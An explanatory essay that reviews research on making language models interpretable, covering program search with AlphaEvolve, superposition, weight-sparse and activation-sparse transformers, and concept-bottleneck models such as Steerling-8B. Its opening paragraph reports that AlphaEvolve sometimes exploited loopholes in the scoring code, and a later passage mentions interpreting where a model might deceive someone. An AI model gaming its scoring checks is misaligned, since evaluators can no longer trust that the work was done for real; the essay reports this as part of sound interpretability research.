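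*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes how mathematicians later used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Sometimes they asked for a program that searches for one good example, such as an efficient arrangement of points. People can read such a program without learning why the example it finds is good. At other times they asked for a program that constructs a solution for every size of the problem. This was harder, but a general construction can suggest a pattern that people can try to prove. AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code, which is easier to notice when people can read the programs it writes.

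This approach needs a task that a fairly short program can do well and an automatic test of whether the program has succeeded. Assigning jobs to machines meets both conditions. Nobody has found a short program that translates as well as a language model, though people tried to write down such skills in the expert systems of the 1980s.

### Whether long programs stay understandable

A system written in code can still be unreadable. The code that runs a language model can be a few hundred lines long, but it is useless without the billions of learned numbers it loads. Google's rule is readable because it contains hardly any learned numbers. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was in between. Anyone who knew chess could understand why it gave a bonus for a passed pawn, but the exact size of the bonus came from tuning over huge numbers of games.

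As a program grows, people usually stop trying to read all of it and rely on its division into parts. They can use a sorting routine without rereading it if they know what it is supposed to do and have good reason to think it does that. This works only if the parts affect each other in a few clearly stated ways. An automatic test that rewards only speed or accuracy does not favor programs whose parts are separate. Wolfram found something similar in the Game of Life, where searches produced patterns with fewer independent parts. Engineers could add a penalty for length or for connections between parts, like the λ in CORELS, but the parts of a short program can still depend on each other in complicated ways.

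AlphaEvolve has also changed code that people rarely read. According to the white paper, it made part of a transformer's attention calculation 32% faster by editing low-level instructions that another program had generated. The researchers compared its versions with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final one was correct for all inputs. People could rely on the result because the original code's behaviour gave them a precise specification. A program that performs a new task may not have one.

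## Language models trained with few connections or few active neurons

Researchers have trained language models whose parts are easier to understand, though nobody has found one short enough to read. They keep the model large but let each neuron connect to only a few others, or let only a few neurons respond to any piece of text. They hope this will prevent superposition, which many of them suspect is the main reason single neurons are hard to interpret.

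### More features than neurons

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons or other dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and recover all five. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

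Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72° apart, and only feature 1 is present. The network estimates each feature's value by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. This gives 1 for feature 1, cos 72° = 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. A ReLU with a small negative bias can set every value except feature 1's to zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, each gets a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

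Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. Two or more of the five features occur together about 8% of the time if each is present 10% of the time, but 81% of the time if each is present half the time. Networks with thousands of dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

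Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which few neurons are active and few are connected. A real neuron would then be hard to read because it helps simulate many neurons in the larger network, and engineers could get a readable model by training the larger network directly. This explanation of opacity differs from Wolfram's, and it implies that understandable substitutes exist but are larger, as his hand-built arrays were.

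In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested the hypothesis on language. They trained a small model with 8,192 neurons in each layer, only 8 of which could be active at a time. Most of these neurons each seemed to respond to one recognisable thing. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical neuron in the imitation drew 80% of its associations from about 150 of the original neurons. For example, one neuron in the imitation combined original neurons that promote body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

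So compression can turn readable neurons into unreadable ones, though the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training makes them unreadable in the same way. Dense models may also be less tangled than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those that sparse autoencoders extract.

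### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of nonzero weights, or connections, in transformers. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero, which helped a little. Most of the models have eight layers, keep 2,048 numbers for each token and read at most 256 tokens at a time. The researchers trained them on Python code written by other language models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive programs. They hoped the simple programs would make circuits easier to find, but didn't test this.

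Training starts with every weight in use. After each step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero, and it gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. One component, a table of which tokens tend to follow which, stays dense. It has about 4.2 million entries, but each is easy to understand, and the table means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

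Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to measure how readable the models were. In each task, a model chooses between two continuations of a program. For example, one task requires it to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. The algorithm freezes everything else at its average value over the training text, so the frozen parts can't carry information about the particular program. The remaining part must reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, which is the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 86%.

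The circuits found this way had about one-sixteenth as many connections in a sparse model as in a dense model with the same overall loss. Freezing only the circuit, rather than everything outside it, made performance on the task collapse, so the model needed those parts.

### A circuit that counts brackets

A small circuit can still be incomprehensible. Gao and colleagues therefore spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The one that closes quotation marks has 9 connections. A more revealing circuit decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is a list inside another list. It works in three steps:

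1. When the model reads an opening bracket, three of the numbers it keeps for that token signal "open bracket".
2. An attention unit in an early layer averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Attention usually favours some tokens over others, but this unit weights them almost equally. The model uses the average as its measure of depth.
3. A later attention unit compares the average with a fixed threshold. Above the threshold, it makes the model write two closing brackets.

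An average is a poor way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A flat list with one opening bracket among 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should close it with a single bracket. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the unpruned model. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would make the model write two closing brackets, and it did. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These predictions are probably the paper's best evidence that the circuit explains something. Anyone who knows the mechanism can predict a class of errors without running the model, even if most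 of its behaviour can't be predicted that way.

However, producing this tidy account took some manual work, which included removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and 59 parts the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

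### What happens as sparse models grow

Removing more connections from a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. A wider model has more possible positions for each connection, and the choice of position carries information in addition to the weight's value. Picking one position out of a billion takes about 30 bits, compared with about 20 for one out of a million.

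More computing power can make language models both more capable and easier to interpret, at least when the models are small. But Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense ones, and much of it goes to multiplying by zero. Tensor cores, the fastest parts of a graphics chip, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On the H100 chip they perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip manages about 60 trillion. Because the nonzero weights are scattered rather than grouped in blocks, a program can either use the tensor cores and do nearly all its arithmetic on zeros, or skip the zeros and run on hardware about one-sixteenth as fast.

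With only one weight in a thousand in use, skipping the zeros would in principle be about 60 times faster, if fetching the scattered weights from memory took no extra time. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros on the slower hardware is faster overall when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero. Their training method kept them from taking full advantage of this. Any zero weight might become nonzero at the next step, so the method calculates an update for every weight. The optimiser, the program that turns these calculations into weight changes, also keeps running records for every weight. When the researchers kept only the most important records, the models learned less well. Training also starts with a dense network, which adds computation, and many neurons end up never being active.

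They think many of these problems can be solved, but don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra space for the wiring that carries each weight to the right multiplier.

For these reasons, Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will train a leading model this way. They would like to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. If a sparse equivalent still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, training it would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

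An option that takes less compute is to use a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal numbers into those of a dense model and back at every layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start the computation in one model and finish it in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

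In one test, researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, with a signal for lines of code that end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both signals were hand-picked and the models had four layers, so the tests show that a bridge can work but not how much of a dense model it could explain.

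### Few active neurons

Restricting activity has a longer history. SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, partly damped weak activity and made more neurons respond to just one concept each. Korznikov and colleagues note that this damping could hide a neuron's other roles instead of removing them. Codebook features, from 2023, forced a model to express its internal numbers at each layer as a few entries from a long list. This gave interpretable features in models of up to 410 million parameters, but such long lists take a lot of memory to store and a lot of computation to search.

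In Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, each layer computes all its neurons as usual, keeps the K most active ones and sets the others to zero. They trained 35 models with different values of K and of M, the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. The final loss was close to

$$\mathcal{L}(M,K)=1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}.$$

Suppose K falls from 64 to 8. The loss rises by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3.2%. To cancel that, M^0.038 has to grow by the same factor, so M must grow by

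$$8^{0.015/0.038}\approx 2.3.$$

A model with an eighth as many active neurons would therefore need about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. This factor ranges from 1.9 to 3.0 when the exponents are set to opposite ends of their confidence intervals.

Sparsity looks less favourable when a sparse model is compared with a dense model rather than with another sparse model. The main Sparse Transformer, with 8 of 8,192 neurons active, had about the same loss as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, so it needed eight times the width. Width also cannot grow indefinitely, because at 16,384 neurons with 8 active, about 23% of the neurons were practically never active.

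The Sparse Transformer's neurons were much more readable than those of a dense model with equal loss. A language model described each sampled neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which other texts would activate it. Its guesses were right 87% of the time for the Sparse Transformer and 61% for the dense model, where chance is 50%. The Sparse Transformer's circuits were also small. For example, in a story where Jack was hungry and went looking for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough to predict the word "eat" with 95% of the full model's probability.

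However, these models have five layers and learned only from short children's stories. Korznikov and colleagues say that models of this size are too small for abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world. The formula might not hold for models that need such reasoning and knowledge.

### What a ParityTransformer costs

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) tried a similar restriction on larger models in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before each block of neurons, their ParityTransformer has to express its internal numbers as a combination of 48 features chosen from about 33,000. Learning and storing all 33,000 features for every layer would add roughly 3.2 billion parameters to a model that has 1.3 billion.

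Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating most features' directions from their index numbers. Each coordinate of a direction depends on a few binary digits of the feature's number, and is positive if those digits contain an even number of ones and negative otherwise. For feature 5, which is 101 in binary, a coordinate based on the outer two digits is positive, and one based on the first two is negative. If the digits are chosen well, any two features' directions are nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere very little. The model also narrows its search by scoring a small group of features first and then only those linked to the highest-scoring ones.

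According to Mack and colleagues, ParityTransformers with 1.3 billion parameters cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as dense models of similar ability. The ParityTransformer reached a loss of 2.808 after 20 billion tokens. A dense model with the same basic design reached 2.828 after 3.0 billion. The ParityTransformer therefore needed about 6.7 times as many tokens, and each token took it 1.22 times as long:

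$$\frac{20}{3.0}\times 1.22\approx 8.1.$$

The multiplier of 14 seems to come from the models with about 200 million parameters, where 9.4 times the tokens multiplied by 1.47 times the time per token gives 13.8. The figures for 1.3 billion parameters support a multiplier of about 8.

The multiplier also depends on how carefully the dense model was trained. In an earlier run planned for 26 billion tokens, the dense model needed 6.82 billion to come within 1% of the same loss, which would have given a multiplier of only 3.6. The 3.0 billion figure is the fairer comparison because it comes from a run whose training schedule was designed to finish at that point. The small dense model had no such run. It stopped after 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens, so its multiplier of 14 may be too low.

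A ParityTransformer is also only partly transparent, because the restriction applies to the input of the neuron blocks but not to attention. Descriptions of its features were somewhat less accurate (80%) than descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from a dense model (86%). Its main advantage is that the neuron blocks receive only these features, so anything the blocks respond to must appear among them. Mack and colleagues could also reverse the model's answers in three tests by editing fewer features than they needed to with sparse autoencoders.

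### Whether sparsity loses ability or only efficiency

These drawbacks have different causes. Current chips are slow at arithmetic on scattered weights, and better chips might reduce that problem. The ParityTransformer nearly avoids it, taking only 22% longer per token. But it still needs 6.7 times as much text because it learns more slowly, and faster chips would not change that.

A sparse model might also be unable to compute as much as a dense one, however long it trains. Mack and colleagues see no obvious limit of this kind, because their models match dense ones on standard tests. But the larger dense models in the comparison had trained on only 3.0 billion tokens. Ruling out a limit would require a ParityTransformer to match a dense model of the same size trained on at least 20 billion tokens.

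The results of Gao and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that extra width can make up for the loss of expressive power in small models, but this could require much more computation in larger ones. Mack and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a dense layer of width d can compute with up to about d² features. If a real layer of width 2,048 came close to that limit, a version with one neuron per feature would need about 4 million neurons. Gao and colleagues suspect that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally useful, because their more complicated circuits still spread some concepts over several neurons.

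Wolfram doubted that training could have succeeded if the computations had to be understandable. These models learned to write simple Python and English under constraints that made them more understandable, so his doubt is too strong for tasks at this level. They needed more neurons, more text or more compute than unconstrained models. The experiments are too small to show whether the extra requirement stays at about the same multiple as models become more capable or grows until training is impractical. Even the larger ParityTransformer has about a sixth as many parameters as Steerling-8B.

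### Whether small circuits explain the whole model

The pruning algorithm can find circuits that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third only some did. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task in which it had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn such a rule. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", had about 10 parts.

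Another of Drori's tasks was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Pruning often left a circuit that used only this trick, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using another method.

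Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. The experiments also replaced pruned activity with zero instead of its average, which makes circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 parts. Still, the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues report depends on a similar algorithm, so it's less certain than it looks. The evidence for their bracket circuit is stronger because the errors they predicted from it occurred in the unpruned model.

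*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests weights one at a time, which avoids having to choose tasks. The method sets a weight to zero and records where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To pass, the rule must apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply must undo at most 25%. A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its rule reliably passes on ten further samples of text.

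| Model | Nonzero weights that are robustly interpretable |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so sparsity probably explains most of the difference between them. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a rule that passed. These figures are probably underestimates, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning or anything the model had to track over a long passage. But a rule that passes describes when a weight matters without explaining what it computes, and at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these models have no such rule yet.

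OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. The 20 tasks are also far simpler than the behaviour people most want to understand. Commenting on the work of Gao and colleagues, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

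Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need AI systems to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". Explaining a leading model in full would be too expensive, so they suggest training a sparse model bridged to the dense one, using only text where the dense model might deceive someone or refuse a request. That would leave most of the dense model unexplained, but it might cover the behaviour that matters most for safety.

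## Language models that predict through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training starts, whereas researchers have to work out what each neuron in a sparse model means. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept applies to the input, and another part makes the prediction from those estimates alone.

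Suppose a shop wants to pick out complaints from its emails, using the concepts "anger", "refund request" and "thanks". For one email, the network estimates these at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. It then adds them up with fixed weights:

$$\text{score}=2(0.9)+1.5(0.8)-1(0.1)-1=1.9.$$

The usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into an 87% probability that the email is a complaint. A clerk who reads the email and finds it polite can set "anger" to 0, which lowers the score to 0.1 and the probability to 52.5%. The clerk can see what drove the prediction and correct it without retraining the model. However, the part that turned the email into three numbers is still an ordinary neural network.

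Training such a model requires examples labeled with both concept values and answers. It uses one loss for errors in the concept values and another for errors in the predicted answers.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The two losses can conflict. Suppose emails that quote an order number are more often complaints. The list has no concept for order numbers, but training can still reduce the prediction loss by making the network raise "anger" from 0.6 to 0.8 when an email quotes one, which researchers call leakage. The score goes up by 0.4 and the predictions improve, but a clerk who reads "anger: 0.8" is misled about why the score rose.

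Leakage is hard to detect by experiment. Madsen and colleagues point out that an explanation can correctly predict what happens when someone changes a concept's value even if the concept's name is incomplete. They imagine a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. In the example, lowering "anger" by 0.2 lowers the score by exactly 0.4, as the weights imply, even if "anger" also contains other information.

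Koh and colleagues prevented leakage by training the two parts separately. The part that makes the prediction learned from the true concept labels, so errors in the prediction could no longer distort the concept values. But separate training also excludes useful information that the list of concepts doesn't cover. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) state in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that, in general, concept values can't contain more information about the answer than the input they are computed from, and they often contain less. This is a serious problem for language models, since a list of topics hardly helps to decide whether the next word is "a" or "the".

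The usual remedy is to add an extra channel in which the network learns unlabelled concepts. Another loss term discourages these from repeating what the named concepts already contain. Order numbers could then go into the extra channel instead of into the concept "anger". But the model can now predict well while barely using its named concepts, so its accuracy no longer indicates how much of it people can understand.

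### The concepts in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, is the strongest case against the supposed trade-off between interpretability and capability. Using results from it and many smaller models, Madsen and colleagues argue that interpretability improves with scale and requires little loss of capability. Guide Labs offers the model through its own product, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

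Nobody had a suitable list of concepts, so the company made one. A language model tagged 44 million short pieces of text, using about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 labels, nearly all of them topics, plus about 80 for tone and a few dozen for other purposes. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion pieces of training text.

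The concept layer comes after the last of the transformer's 32 layers, just before the model scores the possible tokens. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. Besides the named concepts, it has 101,196 unnamed ones, and it keeps whatever the concepts fail to reproduce as a remainder:

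$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad s_y=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

Here h is the transformer's final list of numbers for one position, and k̂, û and ε are the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder. W_y is the list of weights for token y, and s_y is that token's score. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. After "The striker scored a late", for example, the named part might add 3 to the score of "goal", the unnamed part 2 and the remainder 0.5, for a total of 5.5.

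The three parts always add up exactly to the numbers that the transformer produced, but only because the remainder includes everything the concepts miss. The layer therefore doesn't block any information from reaching the output. The model learns to use its concepts through training, which includes randomly switching off the remainder and often replacing the named concepts' activations with the true labels.

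Madsen and colleagues therefore measure how much of each score comes from concepts. They add the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions, ignoring signs, and divide by that sum plus the size of the remainder. The result for Steerling-8B is 0.876. The measure can be high even when named concepts contribute little, because unnamed concepts count fully. If the named part contributed 1, the unnamed part 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 0.875, although only an eighth of the total would come from concepts that people named in advance. The measure can also be high when the named and unnamed parts largely cancel out. With a named part of 4, an unnamed part of −3 and a remainder of 1, it is again 0.875, but the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

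The remainder also matters more than its share suggests. When the researchers removed it completely from a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, which raises the measure to 1 by definition, the loss was much higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would give 25%.

### Whether the names fit

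The Guide Labs team tested the names on people. Nine participants saw lists of words that were unusually common in text with a given label, without seeing the label. Of the lists they rated, they judged 55% to be a recognisable concept, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 of the lists, without knowing where each name came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the automatically generated names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72.

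So the names describe the word lists at least as well as the names people came up with. But the participants judged the list of concepts, which existed before the model. To check whether the model's concepts match their names, the researchers had a language model rate the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the tokens mostly represent the concept.

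One experiment shows how easily an activation's meaning can diverge from its name. During most of the smaller model's training, the researchers replaced the named activations with the true labels half of the time. When they phased this out completely, the average rating leveled off near 2.6 instead of rising to about 3.7. The model's loss and test scores were the same either way, so at least this part of the constraint did not measurably reduce performance.

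Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal numbers should also make it write about that concept. Before the model was trained for this, the method often failed on less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers added them. Additional training improved the results, and a language model then rated the text 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for quality. Before this training, the model had scored 0.91 and 1.59 when the prompt mentioned the concept. Steering therefore expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but made the writing noticeably worse.

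### Matched runs with and without concepts

To measure how much the concept layer worsens prediction, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it on the same data. They tested both ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which learn to restore hidden tokens. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that much compute. They then fitted a power law to these four estimates. They also fitted a separate curve to all the runs to estimate the loss that the models would approach with unlimited compute.

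| Model | Exponent of loss against compute (90% interval) | Fitted floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

They conclude that the concept layer shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and doesn't impose a growing penalty. But a power law has only one exponent, so the shift was bound to look fixed. A shift in the exponent also means that the difference in loss changes with compute. With exponents of −0.060 for the ordinary model and −0.070 for the constrained one, every hundredfold increase in compute lowers the constrained model's loss by about 4.5% relative to the ordinary model's.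 For the diffusion models, the figure is about 8%. If these trends continued, models with concepts would eventually overtake models without them.

Madsen and colleagues don't expect that. They explain that the list of concepts is the same size for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Small models with concepts therefore do unusually badly, and their loss falls quickly as the layer's share shrinks. This faster improvement should end once the share is small. The fitted exponents combine this temporary effect with any lasting one, and nobody can separate the two using these runs.

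The floors are also inconclusive, because their intervals are wide and overlap in both pairs. Taken literally, they would mean that constrained models eventually do better than ordinary ones. Other estimates are just as uncertain. For the diffusion model with concepts, the exponent for how fast the amount of training text should grow with compute is 0.37, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.55.

The runs also span a narrower range of compute than the abstract suggests. It refers to three orders of magnitude, but the budgets increase about 17-fold without concepts, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and about 31-fold with them, from 10¹⁹ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰. Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget with concepts, and 760 times as much as the largest without. Still, the constrained models didn't fall further behind over the range tested, which is evidence against the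 idea that the loss in performance must grow quickly with compute.

### What the 8B model adds

Guide Labs reports no 8B model trained on the same data without concepts. Such a model would have allowed a direct measurement of any capability lost by using concepts at this size. Without it, there is no compute multiplier to compare with those for sparse models.

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B's loss with the loss predicted by a curve fitted to the small models with concepts. The actual loss was 2.72 and the prediction was 2.61, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation. This shows that the losses of models with concepts are roughly predictable, but not how much lower Steerling-8B's loss would have been without the concept layer.

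The small shortfall may be unrelated to the use of concepts. Late in its main training run, Steerling-8B had to fill in text with most of the tokens hidden, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The researchers attribute the drop to the heavy masking. Training on another 150 billion tokens, with less masking and more mathematics and code, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

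Steerling-8B was also compared with six open models of similar size that had more training compute. It averages 51.6% across seven tests, while the six average 57.8%. It beats Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but OLMo 2 7B reaches 67.3%. The gap is larger between the versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averages 33.6%, and the five other models listed average 45.4%. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so neither gap shows the effect of the concepts alone.

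### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues claim that larger models are easier to understand. They measured how well the model recognises concepts, how little the named and unnamed parts overlap, how much of each score comes from concepts, and how well the promoted tokens match the names. All four measures improved with compute among the small models.

The evidence from Steerling-8B is less clear. During its main training run, the match between tokens and names peaked in the first third and then declined, and the overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply in the last third. Further training reduced the overlap, but it rose to a new high of 2.86 during instruction training. The comparison with the small models also depends on the choice of curve. The overlap before instruction training was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based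 on compute alone but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a curve that treats model size and training text separately.

The measure of concept recognition is also hard to interpret. It is an average loss over all 33,732 labels, and for Steerling-8B it rounds to 0.002. But nearly every label is absent from any given piece of text, and in tests the labelling model gave each piece only about eight. A model that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. A loss of 0.002 is therefore not enough to establish that Steerling-8B recognises concepts well.

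None of the four measures directly tests for leakage, and all of them concern the last step of the computation. The design does not limit how the transformer's 32 layers compute the activations. If "legal contracts" raises the score of a word, a reader can see by how much, but not why the model activated that concept. A larger model could use its concepts more cleanly while the computation behind them became harder to follow.

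This limits what we can learn from Steerling-8B about Wolfram's argument. The model is good evidence that a language model can be useful even if its training rewards it for making predictions through named concepts. But the concept layer would work just as well if the layers before it relied on irreducible computation, as Wolfram would expect.

### Tests by other researchers

Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B from outside Guide Labs, although Barbiero had commented on a draft of the company's paper. They found that about 500 named concepts, or 1.5% of the list, were enough to account for nearly all the ways in which small changes to the input alter the model's final numbers. They consider this encouraging, but think 500 is too many for a person to inspect. When they kept only the 16 most active concepts, the predictions depended on exactly those 16 but got worse.

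The figure of 500 calls for some caution because the model computes its concept activations from the same internal numbers as its predictions. A large enough set of activations would therefore account for any change in those numbers, whatever the concepts were called. The test shows that the named concepts carry a lot of the relevant information, but it can't show that their names describe this information correctly.

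Automatic labels are another possible weakness. Barbiero and colleagues showed three vision-language models images of the same digit in different intensities of red and tested whether they could rank the images by intensity. All three made many mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. The test involved only one colour and no text, but the problem may also apply to Steerling-8B, which learned its concepts from labels that other models had produced.

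The same researchers trained small language models from scratch on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They compared an ordinary model with a pure bottleneck, which predicted each token from named concepts alone. The pure bottleneck's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was more than ten times as high, so its loss was more than 2.3 nats higher. An extra channel closed most of this gap, both in a model built like Steerling-8B and in one that let the channel learn freely.

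The researchers' own design did best among the models with concepts. It trains the named part as if it were the whole model, then trains an extra part to correct the named part's mistakes without changing it. Changing a concept's value in this design had about twice as much effect on the next word as in the model with the unrestricted channel. The Steerling-like model showed the weakest effect, but the researchers had to alter its concepts differently, so the comparison isn't exact.

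Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their results don't quite support this. In the abstract they write that their models match ordinary ones, but in the detailed results they report only that their models close most of the gap. More importantly, when they switched off the part of their best model that doesn't use named concepts, it did about as badly as the pure bottleneck. One network can therefore be both understandable and fluent, but most of this one's fluency came from the part without named concepts. Using many more than 623 concepts might narrow the difference, though they didn't test this.

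### Training a model to fit an existing set of features

Sparse autoencoders are normally used to study a finished model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one as a training constraint for models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision network turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, and a small component called a projector converts these lists into a form that a language model can process.

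Training usually adjusts the projector only to improve the answers. Kravets and colleagues added a penalty for translated patches that a sparse autoencoder, trained on the language model's handling of text, can't rebuild accurately. If the autoencoder can rebuild a patch, the features that people have already labelled for text should describe the image too. The penalty roughly tripled how often the most active features matched something visible in the picture. The researchers could also edit the model's representation of an image. For example, subtracting the "dog" feature from the right patches and adding "cat" could change the model's description from a running dog to a running cat.

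The constraint had mixed effects on ability. With the small language model Gemma-2-2B, it generally made test results slightly worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, it improved most of them, whichever vision network the researchers used. With Gemma-2-9B, results held up for one vision network, DINOv2, and fell for two others. The effect evidently doesn't depend on model size alone. But the researchers trained only the projector under the constraint and left the language model and vision network unchanged, so these results can't show how training a whole model this way would affect its ability.

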